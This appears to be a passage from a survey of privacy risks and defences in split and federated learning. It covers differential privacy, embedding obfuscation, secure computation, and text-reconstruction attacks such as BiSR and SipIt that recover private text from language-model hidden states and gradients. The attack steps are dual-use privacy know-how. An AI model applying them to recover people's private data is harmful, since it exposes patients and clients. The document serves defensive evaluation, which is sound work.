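*Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking* (2025) adds Laplace noise of scale Δ/ε to embeddings, where the sensitivity Δ is the largest total difference between any two possible embeddings. It also masks the embeddings at random, which tightens the privacy guarantee.

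If both of the toy classifier's measurements lie between 0 and 3, two embeddings can differ by at most 6 in total. With ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 8.5, while the first number in the embedding only ranges from 0 to 6. This much noise leaves the server with very little information about the patient, and so very little to base a prediction on.

Larger embeddings need much more noise. ResNet-20's embedding at level 7 has 4,096 numbers. If the client limits each to between 0 and 1, Δ is 4,096, and the noise on each number would be thousands of times larger than the number itself. The amount of Gaussian noise depends on the straight-line distance between two embeddings, which is at most 64 here, but it would still need a standard deviation of about 310 for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. This guarantee covers only one message per image, and under the simplest accounting, 100 epochs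 at ε = 1 add up to ε = 100.

Zhu and colleagues concluded that differential privacy is not applicable to split learning, because it would require embeddings that barely depend on the input, which would make the model useless. They didn't test this, but the calculation supports their conclusion when ε is small. A client can still add weaker noise to make attacks harder, but ε would then be too large to guarantee much, so the client would have to judge the protection by testing attacks.

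### What DP-SGD cost in federated distillation

Shi and colleagues used DP-SGD in DS-FL on CIFAR-10, with ten clients and a nearly even mix of classes. They set C to 10 and attacked in the second round, using other clients' models as references.

| Noise σ | ε | Accuracy | Members found at 1% false positives | Error of the label-mix attack (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No guarantee | 59.09% | 15.76% | 0.03 |
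| 0.1 | Over 10,000 | 48.68% | 2.86% | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | Over 5,000 | 41.29% | 2.11% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | Over 2,000 | 28.53% | 1.54% | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 231 | 21.34% | 1.29% | 0.10 |

The smallest amount of noise stopped most of the membership attack but lowered accuracy by more than ten points. In the main tests, a client training alone without noise reached 54.59 per cent accuracy, so a client that needed this protection would have been more accurate training alone.

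The size of the network helps to explain how much the noise harms training. With σ at 0.1, the noise on each number has a standard deviation of 1. Over the roughly 11 million weights of ResNet-18, which the clients trained, the noise has a total length of about 3,300, while the shortened gradients of a batch of 64 images add up to a length of at most 640. For ResNet-20, which has 274,042 weights, the noise would have a length of only about 520. Clients that want differential privacy should therefore try a small network first.

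An ε above 10,000 guarantees practically nothing, yet the attack found few members. Both can be true because ε bounds the best possible attack on the most exposed example, while the experiment measured the average success of one attack. An operator can still use this much noise as a practical defence, but shouldn't tell patients or regulators that it provides meaningful differential privacy.

The noise also made the label-mix attack less accurate. The mix was even enough that guessing equal shares of every class would give an error of roughly 0.05, so the attack was no longer useful at σ = 0.1. It might still work on uneven data. Differential privacy hides a change in one example, and hiding a change in 400 examples multiplies ε by 400.

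### Making embeddings less like their inputs

NoPeek changes what the client's layers learn instead of adding noise. It trains the network to reduce

(1 − α) · L + α · dCor(f(x), x)

where L is the usual loss and dCor is the distance correlation between embeddings and inputs. The client calculates dCor by comparing the distances between all pairs of images in a batch with the distances between their embeddings. It is near 1 if similar images have similar embeddings and 0 if the two are unrelated.

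Zhu and colleagues tested NoPeek against SDAR, their reconstruction attack, on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-20 cut at level 7. They trained SDAR's stand-in network with NoPeek's extra loss term to adapt the attack to the defence.

| α | SDAR's mean squared error | Typical error per pixel, out of 255 | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0220 | 38 | 96.32% |
| 0.1 | 0.0257 | 41 | 96.31% |
| 0.2 | 0.0314 | 45 | 94.83% |
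| 0.4 | 0.0414 | 52 | 94.31% |
| 0.8 | 0.0433 | 53 | 74.57% |

They concluded that NoPeek is "not a viable defense" because, at α = 0.8, their reconstructions were still recognisable and accuracy had fallen sharply. But α = 0.4 is a better setting. It nearly doubles the squared error and lowers training accuracy by only two points, whereas going from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers accuracy by another 20 points and hardly increases the error.

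Their conclusion is right if NoPeek is the only protection. A plain grey picture would have an error of about 0.07 on these images, so the server still recovers a good deal at an error of 0.0414. But NoPeek looks worthwhile as an extra layer of protection. The main uncertainty is how much accuracy it loses, because the accuracy figures are for images the network trained on. An operator should measure accuracy on new images before choosing α.

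Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, offered a much worse trade-off between privacy and accuracy. At a rate of 0.4, it raised SDAR's error only to 0.0237 and reduced training accuracy to 86.07 per cent.

### LightSplit: sending a projection of the embedding

*LightSplit*, from May 2026, shortens the embedding before the client sends it. Before training, the server picks a random d × k matrix R with orthonormal columns, where d is the size of the embedding and k is much smaller. The client sends Rᵀz instead of the embedding z, and the server multiplies this by R to get an approximation of z that is the right size for its layers.

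In the toy example, R could be the single column (0.6, 0.8). The embedding (3, 1) becomes 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, and the server turns this into (1.56, 2.08). The embedding (2, 1.75) also becomes 2.6, so the server can't use this message to tell the two patients apart.

Random projections roughly preserve the distances between embeddings, so the server can still classify them. However, they also preserve differences between individual patients. LightSplit therefore adds a compaction term to the loss, which pulls embeddings of the same class towards their average. The client calculates this term, so the labels stay private.

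Projecting embeddings to fewer dimensions reduces traffic proportionally. Without projection, training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with five clients would transfer 152.6 gigabytes of embeddings and gradients. Sending 1/8 as many numbers reduces that to 19.1 gigabytes, and sending 1/32 as many reduces it to 4.8 gigabytes.

These are SDAR's results on CIFAR-10 in U-shaped split learning, with the cut at level 4. All the protected versions send an eighth as many numbers.

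| What the client sends | Mean squared error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Full embedding | 0.0076 | 0.832 |
| Embedding compressed by a trained layer | 0.0185 | 0.678 |
| Random projection | 0.0163 | 0.524 |
| Random projection, weak compaction | 0.0263 | 0.374 |
| Random projection, strong compaction | 0.0191 | 0.527 |

The projection clearly worsens reconstruction but doesn't prevent it. SDAR's error of 0.0163 with the projection is what it would achieve on an unprotected embedding from a cut two or three blocks deeper. Ordinary trained compression gives a higher squared error than the projection alone, although the reconstructed images keep more of their structure. Strong compaction protected less than weak compaction on both measures, so operators will have to tune its strength.

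The attackers in LightSplit know R and reverse the projection as far as possible before running SDAR. An attacker could also train its stand-in model with the compaction term, as Zhu and colleagues did for NoPeek, and might do better.

UnSplit, an older attack, produced the same black image at every compression level and with five other random projections. This suggests that its search broke down, so its results are weak evidence of how much information was left in the embeddings.

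On CIFAR-100, LightSplit's accuracy fell from 59.5 to 52.8 per cent at eight times compression and to about 51 per cent at 32 times. When the server used a trained network to expand the projections, accuracy fell to 56.5 per cent at eight times and about 52.5 per cent at 32 times. These results fall short of the paper's summary claim that LightSplit retains more than 95 per cent of the original accuracy at up to 32 times compression. The tests also used a different network from the SDAR tests, so nobody has measured the loss of accuracy and the gain in privacy on the same system.

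Clients need to share their front layers to get these results. On CIFAR-10, weak compaction reduced accuracy by 7.5 per cent of its original value when clients shared front layers, and by 33 per cent when each client had its own. LightSplit also has no formal guarantee, and it doesn't protect labels or stop a malicious server.

### Guarding the Middle: noisy inputs and group averages

*Guarding the Middle* (Zaland, Mistry and Bhuyan, February 2026) combines two protections for U-shaped SplitFed. Each client adds Gaussian noise to its images before running its layers. A second server then averages the embeddings of at least three clients and passes only the average to the training server. The averaging is based on k-anonymity, which makes each record indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others.

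The table shows how closely an attacker's reconstructions resembled the originals. Lower scores mean better privacy.

| Network and dataset | Structural similarity, unprotected | Structural similarity, protected |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.547 |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 0.846 | 0.572 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.065 | 0.033 |
| Small network, house numbers | 0.111 | 0.161 |

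The protection helped with ResNet-18 on colour images. The attack had already failed against the other two networks without it, so it could add little there. Accuracy fell by about 2 to 2.5 per cent.

That small loss is surprising because averaging three clients' embeddings mixes three unrelated images, and each client would have to predict its own image's label from the mixture. The paper's pseudocode instead passes each client's own embedding through layers that the group shares, which would explain the accuracy but would hide much less from the server. Anyone implementing the method needs to check which version they are building.

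The second server is also a weak point, because it would receive both the clients' front layers and their embeddings. Secure aggregation would let it average the embeddings without seeing them individually.

Zaland and colleagues describe the noise as differential privacy but report no ε. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, their formula gives an ε of about 2,700 for one CIFAR-10 image, and the formula underestimates ε at values this large. The client also adds new noise every round, which a server could partly average away. Adding noise to each image once and reusing the noisy copy would be safer, because everything the client computes from that copy has the same guarantee.

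Moving the cut had a larger effect. With both protections in place, similarity on CIFAR-10 was 0.762 when the client ran one residual block, 0.547 with two and 0.035 with three. But running a third block requires more computation from the client, and a stronger attack such as SDAR might still succeed at that depth.

### Protecting a model from being copied

Wan and colleagues tried several protections against AdaMSA, their model-stealing attack, with house numbers as the private data:

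| Protection | Accuracy of the client's model | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.11% | 71.25% |
| Unrelated public images (CIFAR-10) | 53.57% | 53.78% |
| Sharing logits only once | 63.41% | 62.49% |
| Gaussian noise on the logits | 65.89% | 65.61% |
| Laplace noise on the logits | 65.22% | 67.64% |

In every case, the copy was about as accurate as the original. The protections made the copy less accurate mainly by making the client's own model less accurate. Sharing logits only once also doesn't protect the first message, and the membership attack with distilled copies works best on that message.

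Wan and colleagues then proposed FedLP, in which the client draws one random number each round and adds it to the logit of a single class for every public example. The client chooses the class for which this would most change the gradients of an attacker's copy of the model. For example, a client with logits of (2, 1) that draws 0.5 might send (2.5, 1), which raises the first class's probability from 73 to 82 per cent.

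In the handwritten-digit tests, when each defence held the copy to 70 per cent accuracy, the client's own model lost about eight fewer points of accuracy with FedLP than with ordinary noise. On house numbers, however, when FedLP reduced the copy to about 61 per cent accuracy, the client's model lost 12.11 points and fell to about 59 per cent, slightly below the copy.

The server might also be able to remove FedLP's noise, because every public example gets the same shift. It could compare the client's average logit for each class with other clients' averages, or correct the copy with a few labelled examples. Wan and colleagues didn't test an attacker that knows how FedLP works. Secure aggregation is better where the design allows it.

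### Computing on data the server can't read

Batbaatar and Yoon (2026), in *TL++*, describe CURE, a split learning system that protects embeddings and labels with homomorphic encryption and encrypts only the server's part of the network. They say the overhead is still substantial for deep networks but give no running times.

The traffic is easier to estimate. At a common setting of CKKS, the encryption scheme CURE uses, one encrypted message holds 8,192 numbers and takes about 1.8 megabytes. Two of ResNet-20's level-7 embeddings would fit in each message, so a client with 4,000 images would upload 3.6 gigabytes per epoch instead of 65.5 megabytes.

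Batbaatar and Yoon's system, from June 2026, uses secure multi-party computation. The client splits each embedding into two random-looking shares and sends them to two servers that must not collude. To hide (3, 1), the client could send (10, −4) to one server and (−7, 5) to the other. Each server applies the toy server layer to its share, subtracting the second number from the first to get one logit and copying the second number to get the other. The results, (14, −4) and (−12, 5), add up to the correct logits, (2, 1).

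This works because the layer is linear. It fails for a layer that replaces negative numbers with zero, which is not a linear operation. If the servers hold 5 and −7 as shares of −2, applying the rule to each share separately gives 5 and 0, which add up to 5 instead of 0. Servers can handle such layers with more elaborate protocols, but these require extra messages.

Batbaatar and Yoon avoided the problem by cutting the network so late that the server ran only linear layers. The split model scored 90.93 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.03 for pooled training. But the clients had to run every convolutional layer, which removes the main reason for weak devices to use split learning. Sharing doubles how many numbers each client sends, although a late embedding has only 512 numbers, compared with 16,384 at the earliest cut. The clients also synchronise their front layers after every batch,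 and a late cut gives them more layers to synchronise.

One of the two servers still sees the labels and the model's outputs. If a client draws the random shares from a limited range, an unusually large share can also reveal something about the embedding, so secure systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit.

Secure hardware avoids the restriction to linear layers. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't normally read. Clients check a signed report of the program running there, then send embeddings that only that program can decrypt, so the server's operator can't use them to reconstruct images. The program computes on the decrypted embeddings, so it can run any network without approximation.

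The clients then have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program. Researchers have also extracted secrets from such hardware by measuring its timing and memory use. The slowdown depends on the chip and how much data moves in and out, so operators should time a few hundred batches with the protection on and off.

### Clinics with weak devices

If 20 clinics want to train an image classifier but their computers can't handle a whole network, U-shaped SplitFed suits them because the server does most of the computation and never receives a diagnosis. The clinics need an early cut, which makes their embeddings easy to invert. The server should therefore run in secure hardware, and a separate organisation should average the front layers.

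LightSplit is a sensible second protection, mainly because it reduces traffic. A clinic that has 2,000 images and cuts ResNet-20 at level 4 would transfer 13.1 gigabytes of embeddings and gradients over 100 epochs, or 1.6 gigabytes with eightfold compression. At one megabyte per second, the transfer would take 27 minutes with compression instead of 3.6 hours.

Before using real patients' images, the clinics should:

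- audit the protected embeddings with SDAR and FORA, and train the stand-in to imitate the protection
- measure how well SDAR guesses the diagnoses
- use SplitGuard or Gradients Scrutinizer during training, because SplitOut requires a copy of the whole network
- compare the joint model with the best model one clinic can train alone

If secure hardware isn't available and the reconstructions are recognisable, the clinics shouldn't send embeddings to a server they wouldn't trust with the images. It may well be cheaper to buy each clinic a computer that can train a small network, and use federated averaging with secure aggregation, than to defend the embeddings.

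### Two firms with different facts about the same customers

If a bank knows which customers defaulted on loans and a retailer knows what those customers buy, neither can run the complete model alone, so they need vertical split learning. The bank should run the server's layers because it has the labels, and its own features then never leave the bank. The firms should match their customer records with a method that doesn't reveal the customers they don't share.

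That leaves the retailer's embeddings and the gradients the bank returns. The retailer can start by sending the smallest possible embedding, one number per customer, which the bank adds to its own score. One number reveals far less about a shopping history than hundreds would, although the retailer sends a new one every epoch. But because the bank only adds this number to its score, the model can't learn from combinations of the two firms' data, such as a purchase that signals risk only in customers with high debts. The firms can also try two, four and eight numbers and keep the smallest size that performs well.

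The gradient for that one number is p − y, so its sign reveals whether the customer defaulted. The bank could add Marvell's noise to the gradients or flip some labels at random before training. If 500 of 10,000 customers defaulted and the bank flips labels with ε = 3, only about half of those labelled as defaulters will really have defaulted, which may be too much noise for a small dataset.

The bank should check whether the gradients it plans to return leak labels. It should also limit the range of the number the retailer sends, because a dishonest retailer could get a loan approved by sending an extreme value. Most importantly, it should check that the joint model beats the bank's own model by enough to justify the extra work, including keeping the retailer online for every prediction.

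### Firms with different models and good public data

Five drug companies have their own toxicity models and can all download a large public set of compounds. Federated distillation lets them keep their models and avoid sending anything computed directly from a private compound. To protect themselves from a curious server, they should fix the public dataset in advance, send probabilities instead of logits, and use a plain average with secure aggregation.

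The companies have to decide whether they distrust the server or each other more. Secure aggregation, which hides individual predictions from the server, prevents it from using Cronus or ExpGuard to filter out false ones. Five companies bound by a contract can probably accept the lack of filtering, especially if each tests the consensus on its own held-out compounds before training on it. A project open to strangers should let the server see and filter individual predictions, and rely on DP-SGD for privacy.

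DP-SGD is also worth trying if even a single compound in the training data is a trade secret. Each company should set a limit on ε for the whole project, preferably below 3, and drop out if the resulting model is worse than one it trained alone without noise.

Each company should audit both its own predictions and the combined predictions for membership leaks and model copying. If the public data has labels, the companies should also compare the joint model with a model trained only on that data.

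## Using the protocols with language models

A hospital that wants to fine-tune a large language model on its patient notes usually can't run the model itself, and the company that owns the model usually won't release the weights. Sending the notes to the company would disclose patient data. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks*, give these constraints as the reason for renewed interest in split learning, which lets each side keep most of what it wants to protect.

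### How split fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of texts. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. It looks up a vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block produces a vector for each token, called a hidden state. The hidden states at the cut layer are what earlier sections called embeddings, except that the client sends one for every token.

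In their main tests, Chen, Qin and colleagues gave the client the first six and last five of LLaMA2-7B's 32 blocks, and the server the 21 in between. They trained only small adapters. The client and server exchange the same messages as in U-shaped split learning, where the client keeps the labels. According to *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, this doubles the traffic compared with sending the labels to the server.

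Sending the labels to the server would reveal the text, because a language model's labels are the text itself, shifted by one token. In "the patient has a cough", the label for "patient" is "has". Any attack that recovers the labels therefore also recovers the document.

The client's share of the model can be small enough to run on cheap hardware. In *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the client's layers of Llama-3.2-3B on a small computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, and the layers used 2.7 gigabytes.

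### Why hidden states give text away

A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 128,000). Its hidden state may have 4,096 values. At 16 bits each, these take 65,536 bits, almost 3,900 times as many. ResNet-20's embedding at level 7 also has 4,096 values, but at the same precision it is less than three times the size of the image. A token's hidden state also carries information about earlier tokens, but an attacker who has already recovered those only has to identify one more.

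Text is also easier to recover exactly than images, because a slightly wrong estimate of a token's vector usually still has the right token as its nearest neighbour. A slightly wrong reconstruction of an image is blurred.

The server's biggest advantage is that it usually already has the pre-trained version of the client's layers, either because it owns the model or because anyone can download it. Fine-tuning changes these layers little, so the server rarely has to build a stand-in for them. Chen, Qin and colleagues tested this by training the client's layers on computer code for up to 24,000 steps before the joint training began. Their attack scored 93 out of 100 without this extra training and 95 after 24,000 steps. It scored 96 against Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA2, using only LLaMA2's original weights.

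### An attack in both directions

That attack, called BiSR, uses the hidden states that the client sends forward and the gradients it sends back:

1. The server runs public text through its copy of the client's first blocks and trains a decoder to turn the hidden states back into tokens.
2. It applies the decoder to the client's hidden states, which gives a first guess at the text.
3. It treats the guess as the labels and uses its copy of the client's last blocks to calculate the gradient they would produce. It adjusts the guess until this gradient matches the client's.
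4. It adjusts the token vectors of the new guess until its copy of the first blocks produces the hidden states the client sent. It then picks the nearest tokens.

The table shows results with the cut after block six and a decoder trained on news articles. The scores are ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, so they are not exactly the share of tokens recovered. If the server guesses "the patient had a cough" instead of "the patient has a cough", it gets four of the five words right and scores 80.

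| Private text | LLaMA2-7B, decoder alone | LLaMA2-7B, full attack | GPT2-large, full attack | ChatGLM3-6B, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday physics questions (PIQA) | 82.8 | 95.8 | 92.6 | 99.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.4 | 96.0 | 99.1 | 90.9 |
| Computer code (CodeAlpaca) | 65.1 | 92.6 | 97.2 | 86.6 |
| Wikipedia articles (WikiText) | 95.9 | 98.5 | 99.8 | 86.5 |

The later steps help most when the decoder's training text is unlike the private text, as with code. Larger batches make those steps less effective but don't affect the decoder.

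The decoder can recover private names it didn't see in training. After training on articles with random substitutes for names, dates and other sensitive details, it scored 96 on such details in the originals. It scored 74 when the training articles had blanks instead.

### Tokens recovered and documents recovered

In *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, Politis and Pappas (2026) counted the tokens an attacker recovered exactly. They split GPT-2, a small model with 12 blocks, after block three or six, and attacked 256 Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens each. The attacker needed only 32 public passages and a copy of the client's blocks.

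The attacker used the public passages to learn a linear map from hidden states to token vectors, which gave it 32 likely tokens for each position. It then reconstructed the text from left to right. At each position, it ran the candidates through its copy of the client's blocks and kept the two versions of the text whose hidden states best matched the real ones. When the attacker also had gradients, it used them to choose half of the candidates, because the gradient at one position depends on the next token.

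These are the percentages recovered:

| Cut and attacker's copy | Tokens, hidden states only | Tokens, with gradients | Whole passages, hidden states only | Whole passages, with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 3, public weights | 97.39 | 98.29 | 43.13 | 55.51 |
| Block 3, client's trained weights | 97.81 | 98.72 | 51.41 | 66.13 |
| Block 6, public weights | 94.20 | 97.38 | 13.71 | 37.77 |
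| Block 6, client's trained weights | 94.81 | 98.27 | 20.23 | 58.55 |

Gradients raise per-token accuracy at block six by about three percentage points but nearly triple the number of perfect passages. An increase of roughly this size would be expected if tokens were independent. In that case, 0.942³², or 15 per cent, of 32-token passages would be perfect without gradients, and 0.9738³², or 43 per cent, with them.

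Counting only perfect copies understates the leak. Without gradients, the attacker got the first token wrong in 47 per cent of passages, but in about a third of those cases its guess differed from the correct token only by a leading space, which a reader wouldn't notice.

The results in the columns without gradients also apply to prompts that a client sends to the model after training. Cutting the model three blocks deeper lowered the attacker's per-token score by only about three points.

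GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and the passages were short, so these exact rates may not hold for a large model and a long contract. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier methods worked poorly on long prompts and proposed an attack designed for long prompts. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) uses the hidden states of a model's last layer, again recovering the text one token at a time.

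### What the proofs of uniqueness imply

Does a deep enough cut eventually destroy the text? Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that it almost certainly doesn't. If a standard language model starts from random weights and trains for any finite number of steps, then with probability 1

s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s) ≠ r(s′)

where s and s′ are prompts and r is the hidden state of the last token. The proof treats the distance between r(s) and r(s′) as a smooth function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that random weights have no chance of landing in it. Some choice of weights separates any two prompts, so the distance isn't zero everywhere, and training doesn't move the weights into the thin set.

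Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the prompt. It tries tokens at the first position until one produces the observed hidden state, then does the same at each later position. It recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2, taking 28 seconds on average for 20 tokens, and every token of 50 shorter prompts from compressed versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

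A message that is unique to one text is not necessarily readable. Encrypting different texts with the same key also gives different results, which nobody can read without the key. SipIt's guarantee requires the exact weights of the client's layers and the hidden state at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues left open how to recover a prompt efficiently from the last hidden state alone.

The guarantee also fails if noise moves a hidden state by more than half the distance between the two closest candidates. Among 100,000 prompts, the two closest states in Llama-3.1-8B were only 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

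An attacker can still identify tokens when the noise is too large for the guarantee to hold. Suppose two candidate tokens have hidden states 0.6 apart, so the guarantee covers noise up to a length of 0.3. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of 4,096 values has a length of about 6.4, which is 21 times the limit. But only the part of the noise that points from the correct candidate towards the other can cause a mistake. That part exceeds 0.3 about once in 740 tries, so the attacker would nearly always choose correctly between the two.

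The guarantee also weakens when the server does not know the weights of the client's layers, but the attack can still work. When Politis and Pappas ran SipIt with GPT-2's public weights instead of the client's trained ones, it rebuilt 44 per cent of passages perfectly at block three.

### Protections tested on text

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to sort banking requests into 77 types and compared several protections. The attack score is ROUGE-1, which measures shared words regardless of order. Before fine-tuning, the model's accuracy was 54.3 per cent.

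| Protection | Accuracy | BiSR's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 96.7 |
| Noise on the token vectors | 62.4% | 95.8 |
| Noise on the hidden states | 52.5% | 96.8 |
| NoPeek | 0% | 97.4 |
| PrivPair | 66.4% | 8.0 |

Fine-tuning with noise on the hidden states left the model worse than it was before fine-tuning, and the noise didn't hinder the attack. Jin and colleagues explain that the server can run its own copy of the last blocks on the noisy hidden states to get the predicted tokens. Training the model to predict text despite the noise also trains these blocks to decode the noisy states.

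Enough noise lowers BiSR's score. Chen, Qin and colleagues raised the noise on LLaMA2-7B's hidden states until the model's perplexity was 269, meaning it was about as uncertain as if choosing among 269 equally likely tokens. At that noise level, an attack that used only gradients still scored 61.

Jin and colleagues' method, PrivPair, adds two small networks at the client. One disguises the hidden states before the client sends them to the server, and the other repairs what the server returns. The client trains both networks together on public text. In the tests, PrivPair made training take about 40 per cent longer, mostly because of the initial work on the two networks.

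The low attack scores may not hold up, because Jin and colleagues didn't retrain BiSR's decoder on disguised hidden states. They reasoned that the server couldn't get matching examples without the client's disguise network. But the client trains the two networks by running public text through the full model with and without the disguise, and the server runs the middle of that model. A server that saved what it received during this training would have plain and disguised versions of the same hidden states. PrivPair needs a test against such a server before anyone relies on it.

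In *The Art of Mixology*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) did give the attacker this opportunity when they tested their method, MixGuard. The client inserts secret random tokens into the text and uses secret numbers to blend its hidden states with those of unrelated texts. It sends the server several blends, unmixes the replies, and corrects the remaining error with a small network trained on public text. It also adds noise to the gradients.

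On school mathematics problems with Qwen3-1.7B, MixGuard lowered accuracy only from 46.9 to 45.5 per cent. It cut the ROUGE-L score of BiSR's decoder, used alone, from 76 to 4, and that of a gradient attack from 74 to 30. Attackers who trained on MixGuard's own messages, or on simulated ones, scored at most 29.

The tests of the full BiSR attack are less convincing. It scored 42 on the unprotected model, far below its own decoder's 76 and the scores above 90 in the original tests on mathematics problems. The version that Chen, Gao and colleagues ran probably didn't work properly, so its low score against MixGuard is weak evidence that MixGuard stops the attack.

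This is what each method costs per example, on short sentences with the same model:

| Method | Computing time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.037 seconds | 8 MB |
| MixGuard | 0.113 seconds | 40 MB |
| Encrypted training (estimate) | 4,455 seconds | 1,920 MB |

At 74 minutes per example, encrypted training is out of the question for most projects.

Politis and Pappas tested a simpler blend, in which each hidden state is three parts real and one part decoy. The attacker recovered at most 1.5 per cent of passages perfectly, but still recovered 83 to 91 per cent of tokens. It recovered about half to two thirds of the names and at least 94 per cent of the numbers, which in a medical record include doses, dates and test results. The blend hid only some of the names, yet it substantially raised the model's perplexity, by 27 to 32 per cent.

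Hiding only the gradients gives little protection, because the hidden states still reveal much of the text. With noise as large as the typical gradient value, the attacker still recovered 96.8 per cent of tokens at block six, compared with 97.4 per cent without noise. Politis and Pappas recommend treating everything a split model sends as no less sensitive than the text itself.

### Sharing logits between language models

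Organisations that can each run a complete language model could use federated distillation instead. The protocol is the same as for image classifiers, but every token in the vocabulary is a class. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and four bytes per score, one prediction takes 512 kilobytes, compared with 40 bytes for ten classes. Predictions for every position in a public document of 1,000 tokens would take 512 megabytes.

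*Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* (2026) reduces the upload size by having each client predict only one token per public text. Each client fine-tunes a shared model on its private data and uploads its logits for the next token after each of 2,048 short texts. The server averages the logits, trains the shared model to match them and sends the model back. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and one byte per logit, each client uploads about 103 megabytes per round.

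Uploading logits takes less traffic than uploading a full set of weights at half a byte each once the model has more than about 206 million parameters, which take up 103 megabytes. But clients that fine-tune adapters only have to upload the adapters. An adapter with 10 million parameters takes 20 megabytes at two bytes each, so using logits may not reduce traffic.

Another option is to send only the highest scores. Nearly all tokens are very unlikely to come next, and *InfiFusion* (2025), which combines several language models into one, drops them because they contribute little. Sending the top 32 tokens takes 132 bytes, with 17 bits to identify each token and 16 for its score. The full prediction takes 256,000 bytes at the same precision. *Communication-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning over Wireless Networks* (2025) varies the number of scores with the quality of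 each client's connection.

Short lists of tokens make secure aggregation harder, because clients will list different tokens. Masks cancel only if every client sends a number for the same tokens, so the clients would have to agree on a list in advance or send full predictions.

Models from different developers usually also divide text differently. One might split "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", while another splits it into "unhappi" and "ness", so their scores don't refer to the same choices and the server can't average them. *Matching Rates and Optimal Allocation for Federated Probe-Logit Distillation* (2026) avoided the problem by using seven models that share GPT-2's vocabulary. *InfiFusion* combines models with different vocabularies and rescales their top scores to a common range, but it isn't a federated system and doesn't have to protect clients' privacy. Federated distillation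 can therefore mix model designs much less freely with language models than with classifiers that share a list of classes.

No published work appears to test what a server can learn from the logits that language-model clients upload. The closest evidence comes from *Leaky Students* (2026), which studied finished distilled models that had learned from text they wrote themselves and had never seen the reference answers. An attacker could still detect which examples had been used in training, even from the text of the models' replies alone. Training the adapters with differential privacy reduced the attack to near chance, but the models also improved less.

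Researchers have also trained networks to recover prompts from next-token probabilities. Such a network could expose private text if a client sends predictions for it. In federated distillation the prompts are already public, so the risk is instead that the predictions reveal data the client's model has memorised.

Sending only the top scores might not reduce that risk. If a drug company fine-tunes a model on its trial reports and the server requests scores for the token after "The name of the new compound is", the highest-scoring token could be the start of a memorised name. A company considering this kind of project can test for memorisation by adding invented names to the training data in a pilot run and checking whether the model gives them high logits. It should also run the membership test for shared logits.
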